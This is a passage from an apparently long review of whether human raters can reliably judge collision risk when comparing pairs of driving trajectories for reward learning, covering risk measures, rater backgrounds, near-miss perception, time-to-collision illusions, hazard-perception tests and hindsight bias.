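They trained a risk score on these pairs with the same Bradley–Terry formula that others use for human choices, then tested it as a collision warning on the 100-Car recordings. With at least 90% of its warnings correct, it gave an average of 4.3 seconds' notice, compared with 2.9 to 3.5 seconds for four existing measures.

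Researchers could show pairs like these to people and score their answers. But a pairwise query requires raters to judge what would have happened if the driver had handled the scene differently, and a recording shows only what did happen. The altered moments come closest to showing the alternative, but their correct answers come from physical reasoning rather than an observed crash. Crash datasets are also small. Li and colleagues had 180 crash and near-crash sequences from about two million miles of driving in the 100-Car study.

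A second option is to compute the risk of each trajectory. Time to collision is one measure of this risk, and newer measures are learned from data. In *Learning Collision Risk from Naturalistic Driving with Generalised Surrogate Safety Measures*, Jiao, Calvert and colleagues (2025) trained a model on how much space road users normally keep in a given situation, and treated unusually small gaps as risky. In tests on 2,591 real crashes and near-crashes, the model gave a median warning time of 2.6 seconds and scored 0.9 out of 1 on a standard measure of accuracy.

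Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Trajectory Is Safer?*, applied a released version of that model to DeepAccident, a collection of simulated accidents. They calculated how often each risk measure would rate a randomly chosen trajectory with a collision as riskier than one without. Jiao and colleagues' model scored 0.57 and a version of time to collision scored 0.69, where guessing would score 0.5. The drop from 0.9 isn't exact because the tests use different accuracy measures, but a risk measure that works well on recorded crashes may not work on simulated ones.

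Luo and colleagues' own measure, FutureRisk, scored 0.79. It starts from the time a driver would need to avoid a crash, which it calculates mainly from reaction time, closing speed and available braking. A neural network can adjust the typical value for the situation by up to a factor of two in either direction. The network also estimates when a collision or a hard evasive manoeuvre is likely. FutureRisk combines the two estimates into a score from 0 to 1, which rises the closer a trajectory comes to an unsafe state and the longer it stays there.

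The researchers took a trajectory that ended in a collision and moved it sideways in small steps. A simpler risk score, based on time to collision, fell from its maximum to zero between two positions only 2 centimetres apart, while FutureRisk changed gradually. If someone had used time to collision to mark raters' answers, whether a rater was right would have depended on those 2 centimetres.

The researchers also used FutureRisk to compare four planners, the parts of a driving system that choose its trajectory. FutureRisk and collision rate gave the same two safest planners, but ranked the other two, UniAD and VAD, in opposite orders. UniAD had the lower average risk score, 0.382 against 0.423, but VAD had fewer collisions.

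In one clip, UniAD's car collided after 0.6 seconds and received a FutureRisk score of 0.962. VAD's car hit nothing during the four-second test, but its distance to another road user fell from 57.8 metres to 3.4, and it scored 0.975. FutureRisk rates the two as almost equally dangerous, although only UniAD's car adds to the collision count.

Luo and colleagues attribute nearly all of the gap in average risk to this clip, but they removed it only from VAD's average and not from UniAD's. Removing it from both leaves about 0.34 for UniAD and 0.38 for VAD, so the gap hardly changes. Fifteen clips for each planner are too few to conclude much about which one is safer, but a rater who preferred UniAD's driving would be right by one standard and wrong by the other.

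The choice of standard also affects how the measure is built. Training FutureRisk without the timing of collisions and hard evasive manoeuvres made it slightly better at picking out collisions, with a score of 0.82. But its correlation with how hard road users had to brake or swerve in collision-free clips fell from 0.28 to 0.08. That correlation probably matters more for marking raters' answers, because most pairs they see contain no collision. Luo and colleagues conclude that fine-grained risk "has no unique ground truth".

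The third option is to simulate the scene many times with small variations. Suppose a car pulls out in front of a van in two different ways. A researcher could run each version 10,000 times, varying the van's speed and how quickly its driver reacts, and count the crashes. If the first version led to 20 crashes and the second to 200, the second would be riskier even if both original clips ended safely. Of the three options, this comes closest to measuring collision risk.

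But the count depends on how the simulated drivers behave. Jiao and colleagues warn that models of road users often fail when people are aggressive or inattentive, as they often are just before a crash. In the Reasonable Crowd scenarios, other road users did not react to the car, so anyone repeating those scenes would first have to decide how those road users should react.

None of these standards is reliable enough to decide which trajectory is safer in every pair. A practical test could start with pairs on which crash-based evidence, computed measures and simulation all agree, and measure how often raters choose the safer trajectory. If raters do badly on those pairs, there is little reason to trust them on harder ones.

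### Who the raters are

Different groups of people may also see different dangers in the same clip. In *Risk perception*, Bazilinskyy, Eisma and colleagues (2020) recruited 800 people from 71 countries through a crowdsourcing website and paid them $0.40 each. Participants watched 16 one-minute dashcam clips from India, Venezuela, the United States and Western Europe, and pressed a key whenever the situation felt risky.

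The 52 participants from India pressed less often than most other groups when the car approached a stationary vehicle on an Indian highway. They also saw less risk in encounters with two-wheelers, including some in the American and Venezuelan films. But they saw more risk than Western Europeans when the car overtook another vehicle on the left, which is normal in most of Europe but wrong in India. Venezuelans were better than others at spotting some inconspicuous roadworks in a Venezuelan city.

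Bazilinskyy and colleagues suggest that people get used to hazards they see every day and become skilled at noticing some of them. But the groups also differed in other ways. Among the Indian participants, 73% were men and 44% mainly travelled by motorcycle, compared with 28% and 1% of the Americans. Motorcyclists might be relaxed about two-wheelers in any country.

When a driver doesn't press the key, it is also unclear whether they missed the hazard or saw it and didn't think it worth reporting. In a study by Ventsislavova and colleagues (2019), Chinese drivers responded to 70% of hazards, Spanish drivers to 80% and British drivers to 85%. But when the film stopped and the drivers had to predict what would happen next, all three groups did equally well. The Chinese drivers seem to have seen the hazards but had a higher threshold for calling them dangerous.

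Pairwise comparisons should remove some of this difference. A rater who finds everything 20% less alarming than other people do will still judge the same clip to be riskier. But comparisons can't remove differences that apply to one hazard and not another. Suppose one clip shows a car passing close to a motorcycle and the other shows it overtaking on the unfamiliar side. All the raters from India could choose one clip and all the raters from Germany the other.

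A developer who hires raters from a single country will therefore probably get higher agreement, and may mistake it for accuracy. Motional requires driving experience in North America, which makes sense for cars that will drive there because local drivers know the local hazards, though they may have stopped noticing some of them. Hiring worldwide doesn't solve this, because the pooled label then depends on how many people from each country happened to sign up.

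Developers would do better to record where and what raters drive, and to report each group's choices separately before pooling them. They could also add a few pairs with well-established differences in risk to the entrance test. Motional's test used pairs that were easy to compare, which screens out careless raters but can't show whether the rest notice a hazard such as a cyclist. The added pairs would test that and show which groups miss which hazards.

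## Near misses in plain view

When a near miss is fully visible in a clip, raters only have to notice that two road users nearly hit each other. They don't have to anticipate a hidden hazard, such as a pedestrian about to step out from behind a van. This should be the easiest kind of danger to judge, so if people can compare collision risk from clips at all, the evidence should show up here.

### Untrained viewers and a trained method

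Traffic engineers have long used human observers to grade near misses, with methods such as DOCTOR, the Dutch Objective Conflict Technique for Operation and Research. Kraay, in *Die Niederlandische Konfliktbeobachtungstechnik 'DOCTOR'*, defines a conflict as a critical situation in which road users will probably collide, with damage and injuries, unless someone changes speed or course. Observers grade each conflict from 1 to 5 by the chance of a collision and its likely consequences.

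In the early 1990s, Kruysse and Wijlhuizen showed films of conflicts to untrained people and asked how dangerous each one was. The ratings were consistent and predicted the DOCTOR measure well. Yastremska-Kravchenko (2025), in *Microscopic behaviour analysis using video recordings*, reports that experts and lay people agreed strongly. The experts were no more consistent than the lay people, and they did not base their ratings on the aspects of a conflict they considered important.

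One experiment in the series split each film into an opening and a closing stage. The closing stage contained most of the information about how near the road users came to each other, but it did not affect how dangerous people thought the whole conflict was. They seemed to decide from how the road users converged and from the moment one of them began to brake or swerve.

The match with DOCTOR is encouraging, but DOCTOR's score for the likely consequences is itself an observer's opinion. Svensson's 1992 validation study of a Swedish method for grading conflicts was a stricter test. According to Yastremska-Kravchenko, the study covered several hundred intersections and compared several ways of identifying serious conflicts. Some used thresholds for time to collision and speed, and one used a rating of how dangerous the conflict seemed. The conflicts identified by the danger rating correlated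 most strongly with police-reported accidents.

This is better evidence than agreement between raters, because the accident reports did not depend on the ratings. However, it concerns whole intersections rather than individual encounters. Observers could misjudge many encounters, and their counts would still correlate with accidents if the mistakes were spread evenly across intersections. Mistakes would not average out this way when a rater compares two clips.

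People may judge collision risk well partly because they notice things that a single measure leaves out. Yastremska-Kravchenko describes a study by Johnsson and colleagues of cyclists and turning vehicles in Denmark, Norway and Sweden. A low threshold for time to collision identified the conflicts that observers considered severe, but it also produced 95% false alarms. In these false alarms, both road users had seen each other well in advance and had adjusted their speeds and paths. The study used the observers' judgement as its standard, so it can't show that they were right. Still, a reward function that treated every well-timed turn as a near-crash would strongly discourage a car from turning.

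### What makes an encounter look dangerous

Yastremska-Kravchenko, Laureshyn and colleagues (2022), in *What constitutes traffic event severity in terms of human danger perception?*, used a task very close to a pairwise query. They collected films from five European countries of 107 encounters in which a cyclist rode straight through an intersection on green and a motor vehicle turned across the cyclist's path. The encounters ranged from normal interactions to near-accidents.

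Eight traffic safety experts and ten other people each compared 60 random pairs of films and picked the more dangerous encounter in each pair. They could rewatch the films and could rate the two encounters as equally severe. They were asked about danger, unlike most raters in reward learning, who are asked which option they prefer. Their answers were consistent, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.79 to 0.82, and the experts' answers did not differ significantly from the others'.

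The researchers then looked for measurements of the encounters that would predict these choices. Two of the measurements need some explanation.

The first, T2, is the time until the later of two road users would reach the point where their paths cross, if neither changed speed or path. Suppose a cyclist will reach that point in 2 seconds and a car in 3. They will miss each other, so their time to collision is undefined, but T2 is 3 seconds. If two road users are on course to collide, T2 equals the time to collision. Laureshyn, De Ceunynck and colleagues (2017), in *In search of the severity dimension of traffic events*, give a good reason for including both kinds of encounter, which is that drivers who are about to miss each other by a very short time react just as they would if they were about to collide.

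The second, Delta-V, is the sudden change in velocity that a road user would undergo in a collision. If the two stick together on impact, it is

Δv₁ = m₂/(m₁ + m₂) × √(v₁² + v₂² − 2v₁v₂ cos α),

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, v₁ and v₂ the speeds, and α the angle at which they approach. Take a car of 1,500 kilograms and a cyclist who weighs 90 kilograms with the bicycle, each travelling at 5 metres per second and meeting at a right angle. The cyclist's velocity would change by 6.7 metres per second and the car's by only 0.4. Delta-V therefore captures how badly the lighter party would come off.

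The most useful measurement in the model that best predicted the raters' choices was T2 at the moment somebody began to brake or swerve, followed by the cyclist's Delta-V at the same moment. So the raters took account of both closeness and likely consequences, much as the definition of collision risk requires. In this model, reducing T2 by one second increased an encounter's perceived danger as much as increasing Delta-V by 1.9 metres per second.

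It is hard to know whether that trade-off is sensible. Laureshyn and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that the share of two-vehicle collisions in which someone dies rises with the fourth power of Delta-V. If the rule held for cyclists too, raising Delta-V from 6.7 to 8.6 metres per second would make a death about 2.7 times as likely. The model describes how much weight the raters gave to the consequences, but crash data would be needed to judge whether they gave enough.

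The model's area under the ROC curve was 91.7%, where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. It did about as well on the 20% of pairs that the researchers held back, although these came from the same 107 films. A model without the measurements from the start of the evasive action scored 86.6%. The final margin of the near miss, which is the time between the first road user leaving the crossing point and the second arriving, did not help predict the choices in any of the models.

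That fits the earlier experiment with divided films, and ignoring the final margin can be sensible. If a driver brakes as hard as possible and stops five metres short of a cyclist, the final gap is comfortable, but something has gone badly wrong. However, a pairwise query may compare two trajectories through the same scene that start almost identically and differ mainly in the final margin, and these experiments give little reason to think that raters would pay attention to it.

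### Close calls in which nobody brakes

If people rely so heavily on evasive action to judge danger, they may not recognize a near miss in which nobody brakes or swerves. In Yastremska-Kravchenko's model of all 1,003 usable answers, when two encounters were alike on the model's other measurements but only one included evasive action, the odds were about five to one that raters would call the one with evasive action more dangerous. The encounter without it would have needed a lowest T2 about 1.1 seconds shorter to look equally dangerous.

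Hard braking deserves some of the extra weight it gets, since a driver who brakes hard has usually seen a problem. But drivers often fail to react before a crash. Yastremska-Kravchenko cites an analysis of a German accident database in which drivers had not braked in at least 30% of collisions between cars and pedestrians. The near misses most like those crashes would also involve no braking.

Closeness alone can look dangerous to raters if it is easy to see, even when nobody takes evasive action. In 130 of the answers, at least one of the two films contained no detectable evasive action. For these answers, T2 was again the strongest predictor, and a model based on it and four other measurements scored 93.1%. Raters also tended to see more danger when the car went before the cyclist. Similarly, in the motorway study by He and colleagues, a clip of a car following closely reached a peak of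 about 5.4 on the ten-point scale of perceived risk, slightly higher than the 5.1 for a clip in which the car ahead braked.

Researchers in India had five observers rate 1,141 encounters at six uncontrolled intersections. In 236 of them, no one took evasive action. In one, two motorised two-wheelers crossed at a right angle without slowing down, and the researchers considered it risky. The observers were quite consistent (Cronbach's alpha was 0.82), and evasive action was the second most important predictor of their ratings, after distance. But the researchers had trained them and told them beforehand that risk depends on both closeness and evasive action. So the ratings are better evidence that people can apply such a rule than that they would come up with it themselves.

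Even a careful viewer may be unable to tell why nobody reacted. Yastremska-Kravchenko uses Tarko's distinction between encounters that go as the road users intend and those that follow a lapse of awareness. A driver and a cyclist who have made eye contact may pass a metre apart on purpose, while two people who haven't noticed each other may pass just as close by luck. Clips of the two encounters could be identical, but a driver who regularly failed to notice others would eventually hit someone.

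Simulation can remove the evidence of a near miss. In the Reasonable Crowd clips, for instance, other road users did not react to the car. If a car cuts in front of a real cyclist, the cyclist brakes or wobbles, and a viewer sees that something is wrong. A simulated cyclist on a fixed path keeps riding, so the encounter looks calmer than it would on the road unless the two collide.

### Distance counts for more than speed

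The study by He and colleagues is much larger than the others. Because they scripted the events, they could test what changed people's ratings. They created 105 motorway events of four types. In three types, they varied the starting gap (5, 15 or 25 metres), the cruising speed (80, 100 or 120 km/h) and how hard another car braked (2, 5 or 8 metres per second squared). Each participant watched 16 events in six-second clips and rated every clip from 0 to 10.

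All three factors affected the ratings, but by very different amounts. The table gives the effect size η² for each factor, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings associated with it.

| Event | Gap | Speed | Braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead brakes hard | 0.321 | 0.023 | 0.006 |
| Another car merges in front, then brakes | 0.169 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| The rated car merges into traffic | 0.136 | 0.018 | 0.005 |

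People are right to consider the gap between two cars, and how hard the car ahead brakes should also matter a great deal. For example, a car is following another at 100 km/h with a gap of 15 metres. It responds half a second after the car ahead brakes and can brake at 8 metres per second squared. If the car ahead brakes at 2 metres per second squared, the following car loses only about 30 centimetres of the gap before matching its speed. If the car ahead brakes at 8 metres per second squared until it stops, the following car stops about one metre behind it.

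The comparison in the table is somewhat biased against braking, because the gap was visible in every clip, while braking could affect only the clips in which it happened and those that followed. The researchers also varied the gap fivefold and the speed by only half. These factors probably don't explain the whole difference in effect, since braking varied fourfold and its effect was still 27 to 85 times smaller than the gap's.

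In *Predicting perceived risk of traffic scenes using computer vision*, 1,378 people rated the risk in 100 still images from dashcams on German roads. The split-half reliability was 0.98, meaning the average ratings from one half of the group almost exactly matched those from the other half. Averages over hundreds of people can agree this well even if individuals differ a lot. A still image doesn't show closing speed, so the agreement must have come from other things, such as how near the other vehicles were or what kind of road it was.

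The data from He and colleagues shouldn't be used to show how well people agree, because the researchers removed some of the disagreement. They compared each person's sequence of ratings for an event with the group's average sequence and dropped the person's sequence if the correlation was below 0.3. The 2,164 people who passed the earlier checks had 84 clips each to rate, or about 182,000 ratings, and 141,628 remained. Many of the missing 22% probably came from people who weren't paying attention, but some may have come from people who had noticed something the others hadn't.

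The remaining ratings closely followed the movements of the cars. A neural network used those movements to predict the level of perceived risk that the researchers had inferred from the ratings, with an average error of 0.51 points in events it had not seen. Two physics-based models of perceived risk were off by 1.62 and 2.12 points. This is good evidence that the ratings were systematic. However, the study by He and colleagues did not compare the ratings with actual risk, so the raters could have been systematic and still given too little weight to speed and braking.

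### How an approaching car looks to the eye

There is a possible explanation for this in the way people judge when something will reach them. One clue comes directly from the growth of an object's image. A car of width S at distance D takes up an angle of about θ = S/D in the viewer's eye. If it approaches at speed v, the angle grows at a rate of about Sv/D². Dividing the angle by its rate of growth gives

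τ = (S/D) / (Sv/D²) = D/v,

which is the time to collision. The width cancels out, so a viewer could in principle tell when the car will arrive without knowing its size, distance or speed. For a car 1.8 metres wide, 40 metres away and approaching at 10 metres per second, the angle is 0.045 radians and grows by 0.01125 radians per second. The ratio is 4 seconds, which is correct.

Viewers can use this clue only if they can see the growth. In *Estimation of time to vehicle arrival*, adults' estimates varied systematically with the actual arrival times only if the angle grew by at least about 0.002 radians per second. The image of a car approaching at 10 metres per second reaches that rate 9.5 seconds before arrival, but at 30 metres per second the same car's image reaches it only 5.5 seconds before. Viewers therefore get less warning of a faster car, which is also harder to avoid.

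A small screen shortens the warning further. If a laptop shows the road at a third of its natural size, the angle and its growth both shrink to a third, so their ratio is still correct. But if the same threshold applies on a screen, the growth of the faster car becomes visible only 3.2 seconds before it arrives. Until then, the viewer has to rely on something else, probably the car's apparent distance.

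In a bird's-eye view, the image of the car doesn't grow as it approaches, so the viewer has to judge from the shrinking gap between two shapes when they will touch. The gap divided by the speed at which it closes still gives the time to collision, but this is a different judgement from the one drivers practise every day. The camera position can also affect it. In five experiments, 62 observers predicted when two objects would collide, and they responded relatively earlier when they saw the scene from further away or from a lower height.

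### Errors that change the order

Raters can misjudge arrival times and still compare two clips correctly. In *Estimation of time to vehicle arrival*, adults' estimates averaged about 60% of the true times. A rater who shortened every arrival time in that proportion would still put two clips in the right order. The rater may get the order wrong if an error affects one clip more than the other.

Speed causes an error of this kind. In *A binary acceleration signal reduces overestimation in pedestrians' visual time-to-collision estimation*, participants underestimated arrival times more for slower cars than for faster ones. The slower car was nearer than a faster one with the same time to collision, so the researchers suspect that people partly judged by distance. If so, in the earlier example of two cars each two seconds from a stationary van, the slower car at 20 metres would seem more urgent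 than the faster, more dangerous car at 60 metres.

A vehicle's size also affects people's judgment of when it will arrive, even though size cancels out of the formula for τ. People can have the illusion that a distant lorry will arrive before a nearer motorcycle, which suggests that they don't rely on τ alone.

Raters may be more prone to this illusion than people who have to get out of the way. In *Does the Size-Arrival Effect Occur With an Active Collision-Avoidance Task* (2021), participants wore virtual reality headsets and watched objects approach. The illusion appeared when they pressed a button to show when a hidden object would have hit them and when they said which of two objects would arrive first, but not when they had to duck. People comparing clips also make judgments without having to move out of the way. The result may not apply fully to driving, though, because drivers waiting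 to turn also judge distant vehicles without acting at once, as the researchers point out.

A vehicle's size may have the opposite effect when the vehicle is seen from another angle. *Design of a hesitant movement gesture for mobile robots* describes a separate illusion in which a large object seems to move more slowly than a small one travelling at the same speed. The early-arrival illusion usually involves an object seen from the front, so the camera angle may determine which illusion is stronger. A lorry approaching head-on might seem to arrive sooner than it does, while the same lorry crossing the screen from left to right might seem slow enough to pull out in front of. Nobody appears to have tested this with pairs of driving clips, but confirming it would be awkward for developers, because changing the camera angle could change which trajectory people preferred.

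The other clips in a batch could also shift people's judgement. Participants in *The role of arousal in the estimation of time‐to‐collision of threatening stimuli* generally underestimated arrival times of 3.5 to 5 seconds but not 3 seconds, the shortest in the experiments. The researchers think people's estimates were pulled towards the average of the times they had seen. If raters do the same, a car with one second to spare could seem less urgent among clips in which most cars have five.

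People's errors in judging when a collision will happen don't always go in the same direction. They usually expect an approaching object to arrive sooner than it does, which leaves them a safety margin. But in *The effects of automation level and takeover lead time on time-to-collision judgments*, participants who took over from a failed automatic system mostly expected collisions later than they would have happened. Pedestrians' tendency towards caution is therefore not enough reason to assume that raters share it.

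In the study of slower and faster cars, people's estimates varied less when the arrival time was short, so raters should judge a near miss with one second left more precisely than an encounter with five. But when two objects approach the viewer head-on, most studies have found that people need a difference in arrival time of between a third and half a second to detect it, although one earlier experiment put the figure at only 50 milliseconds. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 7 metres in half a second, which can easily be the difference between a near miss and a comfortable pass.

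Most of these experiments used films, screens or headsets, so they are reasonably close to what raters do, but they may be less informative about how people behave on a road. Feldstein and Dyszak (2020), in *Road crossing decisions in real and virtual environments*, warn that people have behaved differently in virtual environments than in real ones. This is a second source of error, in addition to the illusions, for a developer who wants to use simulated clips to teach a car to drive on real roads.

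### The cyclist in the drawing

Pohl and colleagues' experiment did not require difficult judgements about time. Almost everyone rejected the trajectories that hit a car or a pedestrian, but seven of 20 people chose the one that hit a cyclist, probably because the cyclist was hard to see in the bird's-eye drawing.

The lengths of the trajectories support this explanation. The trajectory that hit the cyclist was longer than the safe one (79 steps on the researchers' grid against 72), so nobody could have chosen it to save distance. In the pedestrian pair, the trajectory with the collision was shorter (61 steps against 76), but only one person chose it. People who would take a longer route to avoid hitting a pedestrian probably wouldn't knowingly choose a longer route that hit a cyclist.

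A preference for straighter or simpler manoeuvres could also have played a part here, as the researchers think it did for some people in two of the pairs without a collision. The instructions may have contributed too. The researchers explained the symbols for road users and parts of the road, but they encouraged participants to use their own judgement about which trajectory was preferable and did not tell them to look for collisions.

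With so few answers, the error rate is very uncertain. If seven of 20 people make a mistake, the true rate in a larger group could plausibly be anywhere from about 18% to 57%. Also, only one pair included a cyclist, and a different drawing, with the cyclist on a plainer background or further from other objects, might have produced no mistakes.

The program that ranked the trajectories checked at every step whether the car's outline overlapped another and subtracted a fixed penalty if it did. The penalty was the same for a bicycle that was hard for a person to see as for a bus. The program is therefore a good check on human answers when the question is only whether two outlines touch, provided that the system supplying the outlines has detected everything.

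The experiment can't show how people judge near misses, because every road user except the rated car stood still and so couldn't swerve. The trajectories were series of moves on a grid, without realistic speeds or braking, so raters had no closing speed to estimate. Pohl and colleagues list the static scenes and the coarse 200-by-200-cell grid among their study's limitations.

A coarse drawing would probably make near misses harder to judge than collisions. On a 200-by-200 grid covering an area 100 metres square, each cell would be half a metre wide. A car that passed 20 centimetres from a cyclist could then look the same as one that clipped the handlebars. Raters could not tell which was safer, so their answers would be close to random or would depend on some other difference between the trajectories.

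Researchers could fairly easily find out how many such mistakes come from the display. They could show people the same pair again with the cyclist drawn larger and in a stronger colour, and ask them after each choice whether the car had hit anything. If nearly everyone then rejected the collision, the drawing caused the original mistakes. If a third of people still chose it after correctly reporting that the car had hit a cyclist, developers would have a more serious problem.

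## Hidden hazards and judgement after the outcome is known

Raters can see the danger when a car stops half a metre from a cyclist, but many hazards are hidden behind a parked vehicle or round a corner, and they usually stay hidden. In the United States, something blocked the driver's view of the pedestrian in 13% of pedestrian crashes and 17% of pedestrian deaths between 2005 and 2009, according to government figures cited in *Contingent negative variation during a modified cueing task in simulated driving*.

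### A parked van

Suppose two cars pass a parked van, one at 50 km/h and the other at 30 km/h. Once in 10,000 passes, a child steps out from behind the van, 15 metres ahead of the car. Each car takes one second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. The distance it needs to stop is

d = vt + v²/(2a),

where v is the speed, t the reaction time and a the braking. The slower car needs 8.3 + 5.0 = 13.3 metres, so it stops just in time. The faster car needs 13.9 + 13.8 = 27.7 metres. It covers almost 14 of the 15 metres before it even starts to brake, and hits the child at about 48 km/h.

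In the other 9,999 pairs of clips, nobody steps out, and the only visible difference is that one car takes longer. If it drives at 30 km/h for 50 metres, it loses 2.4 seconds. A rater who judges by what happened will prefer the faster car in all 9,999 pairs.

Slowing down is still better unless a total delay of 24,000 seconds (under seven hours) is worse than hitting a child. In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand proposed a similar test of negligence, in which a precaution is required if its burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the harm's size. The test applies to the decision to pass at 50 km/h, which is equally bad in all 10,000 passes.

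There are two ways for a driving system to learn to slow down near vans that could hide a child. Raters can mark down the faster car in every pair because a child might have stepped out. Or they can judge only what did happen, provided that they see some collisions and reject them strongly enough, and that the system trains in a simulator where children step out from behind vans as often as they do on real streets. The second way is easier for raters, but developers rarely know the true frequency, and an ordinary set of clips probably won't contain the collision, so it matters a lot whether raters consider a hidden child when the clip doesn't show one.

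### Predicting what the van might hide

Hazard-perception tests provide the best evidence on this. In the usual version, which learner drivers in Britain must take, people watch films shot from the driver's seat and press a button when they notice a hazard developing. In "What happens next?" tests, like the one on which Chinese, Spanish and British drivers did equally well, the film cuts to a black screen just before the hazard appears, and people say what was about to happen.

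Crundall, in *Hazard prediction discriminates between novice and experienced drivers*, reports three experiments of this kind. In one, 30 students with driving licences watched 20 clips with a hazard and ten without. In half the hazard clips, the source of the danger was visible beforehand, such as a pedestrian on the pavement about to step into the road. In the other half, the surroundings were the main clue, such as a parked bus with a pedestrian behind it. The students earned points for saying what the hazard was, where it was and what it would do.

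Participants scored 79.7% on the visible hazards and 61.4% on the hidden ones. Most of the difference came from the novices, who had held a full licence for less than a year or not at all. The experienced drivers, who had held one for 3.4 years on average, did about equally well on both kinds. This suggests that people learn to anticipate hidden hazards fairly quickly, which is encouraging because many raters have driven for much longer than 3.4 years.

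However, the test was easier than a preference comparison would be. Two-thirds of the clips contained a hazard, the students knew to look for one, and the film stopped at the critical moment. Even so, they were less confident in their answers about hidden hazards than about clips with no hazard. A rater who only vaguely suspects that a child might be behind a van could easily give more weight to an obvious delay.

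The usual timing also made the task easier. In another of the experiments, Crundall stopped some clips about 1.25 seconds earlier, when the first clue had only just appeared, and average scores fell from 88.1% to 56.9%. The driver of the faster car in the van example needs two seconds' warning to stop, and so has to slow down before there is any sign of a child.

A rater can also see the van and still not regard it as a reason to slow down. *Effects of hazard types on drivers' risk rating and hazard response* describes studies in which novices spotted hazards about as quickly as experienced drivers but took longer to respond to them.

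A single score for a clip may also hide what a rater noticed. In *Evaluating bicyclists' risk perception using video clips*, Lehtonen, Havia and colleagues (2015) had 19 frequent and 19 infrequent cyclists watch films of cycling in Helsinki and move a slider to show how much caution each moment required. The frequent cyclists raised the slider more often, which suggests that they anticipated more hazards, but their overall level of caution was no higher. A study that collected only one score per clip might have missed this difference. Nearly all the frequent cyclists had often cycled the filmed routes, though, which gave them an advantage beyond cycling experience.

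Raftery and Wundersitz (2026), in *Literature Review on Hazard Perception Tests*, point out that novices and experienced drivers differ when the screen goes black but not when the last frame stays visible. They think this is because the pause warns people that something is about to happen and gives them time to look for it. A frozen frame is therefore no use for telling good drivers from bad ones, but it might help raters. If a clip paused 30 metres before the van, even an inexperienced rater might think about what could be behind it.

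### Test scores and later crashes

Someone who does well on hazard perception tests may still drive badly, so researchers have compared test scores with crashes. In *Can a video-based hazard perception test used for driver licensing predict crash involvement?*, their study of new drivers in Queensland, Australia, Horswill, Hill and Wetton found that those who failed the test were 25% more likely to crash in the following year (plausible range 6% to 48%), after adjusting for age, sex and how much they drove.

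The other studies that Raftery and Wundersitz review give mixed results. The one they consider most reliable used official records of 20,822 young drivers in New South Wales. Those who had failed the test at least twice before passing had 1.83 times the crash risk of those who passed first time, but the increase appeared only in men. In a large British survey, drivers with high scores reported 4.5% fewer crashes of the relevant kinds than those who had barely passed. An American study found no correlation between scores and crashes reported to the police.

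What people notice in films is weakly related to how safely they drive. If 10 in 100 drivers who passed had a crash within a year, a 25% increase would mean 12 or 13 in 100 among those who failed. A developer could reasonably use such a test to screen out raters who miss most hazards, but small differences in score would be a poor guide to whose judgement to trust. These studies measured the crashes of the people who took the test, and none tested whether high scorers were better at choosing the safer of two trajectories.

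Training raters for hazard-perception tests may not help much. Raftery and Wundersitz conclude that this training improves test scores but find only limited evidence that it reduces crashes. Raters might learn to name the hazards in the training films without getting better at judging how much risk a car should take near them.

### Knowing how the clip ends

Hindsight bias means that people who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result, even when the result depended on luck. A rater who has just seen a child run into the road might think the driver should have known the child would appear (hindsight bias). If no child had appeared, the same rater might think that driving at 50 km/h was fine because nothing happened (outcome bias).

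Courts also judge actions after the outcome is known. Roese and Vohs (2012) note that in many countries, courts may judge defendants only on what they could reasonably have known when they acted. Raters need to apply the same standard if their choices are to measure risk.

The more dangerous driver can even have the better outcome. Suppose both cars start 50 metres before the van, and the child steps out 4.5 seconds later. The faster car passed the van almost a second earlier. The slower car is still 12.5 metres away, slightly less than its stopping distance, so it hits the child at about 12 km/h. A rater who sees both clips to the end will almost certainly prefer the faster car.

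If the child could step out at any time, the slower car would still be safer. For 1.6 seconds it is too close to the van to stop, compared with 2.0 seconds for the faster car, and it would usually hit the child at a much lower speed. But a single pair of clips shows the child stepping out at only one of the possible times.

In *The Propensity Effect*, Roese, Fessel and colleagues (2006) found that stopping a clip before the outcome, which keeps hindsight out of the judgement, can cause a different error. They described traffic accidents to some people in text with diagrams and showed others computer animations. Some people learned only about the driver's mistake, while others also learned about the accident that followed. Hindsight bias was more than twice as large with the animations. But the people whose animation stopped just before the accident were the most certain that it would happen,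 even more so than those who had watched to the end, as the magazine The Psychologist reports.

The researchers called this the propensity effect and found it only with animations that stopped shortly before the accident. They think people see where the vehicles are heading and become too sure of the result. A clip that stops at the last moment could therefore make a visible threat look worse than it is. It wouldn't exaggerate the danger to a hidden child in this way, because the rater can't see the child moving towards the road.

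*What will the car driver do?*, a study of 1,030 people by Kovácsová, de Winter and Hagenzieker (2019), shows how much the stopping point matters. Participants watched films from a cyclist's point of view in which a driver failed to give way at a junction. Five of the films came from crashes and four from near misses. The researchers froze each film at one of five moments before the conflict, all within about a second of each other. Participants rated the risk from 1 to 7 and predicted whether the driver would let the cyclist go first.

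| | Earliest stop | Latest stop |
|---|---|---|
| Risk rating, near misses | 3.71 | 5.07 |
| Risk rating, crashes | 3.45 | 5.61 |
| Correct predictions, near misses | 57% | 81% |
| Correct predictions, crashes | 27% | 66% |

At the earliest stopping point in the clips, people considered the near misses slightly riskier than the crashes, but by the latest they considered the crashes riskier. Because the averages come from different junctions, they can't show that any one person would have changed their mind about a pair. Still, a second of film was enough to change which group of clips looked more dangerous. By the latest stopping point, when predictions were most accurate, the cyclist was too close to avoid a collision by braking.

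That suggests stopping clips while the driver still has a choice. For the faster car in the van example, this means at least 28 metres before the van. But raters then can't see how well the car handles what happens next, which is also part of good driving. Developers could ask raters about the approach first and then show them the rest of the clip. Waymo's raters, by contrast, see the logged future.

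Raters can also see too much before anything has happened. In a University of Illinois News Bureau release, Roese and colleagues warn that animated reconstructions give observers far more information than the drivers had at the time. A bird's-eye view that shows a child behind the van has the same problem, because raters would see the faster car heading for a child its driver couldn't have seen. If the drawing leaves the child out, raters see an empty street. Neither version puts them in the position of the driver, who saw a van that might have had someone behind it.

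None of these experiments asked people to choose between two trajectories through the same scene, so the size of the effect on pairwise queries is unknown. The great majority of clips end safely, so the most common effect is probably to give raters one more reason to think that the faster car did nothing wrong.

### When the car detects more than the clip shows

In the cases so far, the rater has known at least as much as the driver, but a driving system may have information that neither of them has. For example, its sensors might detect a child's feet under the van when the clip doesn't show them. If the car slows down, it will seem to the rater to be wasting time.

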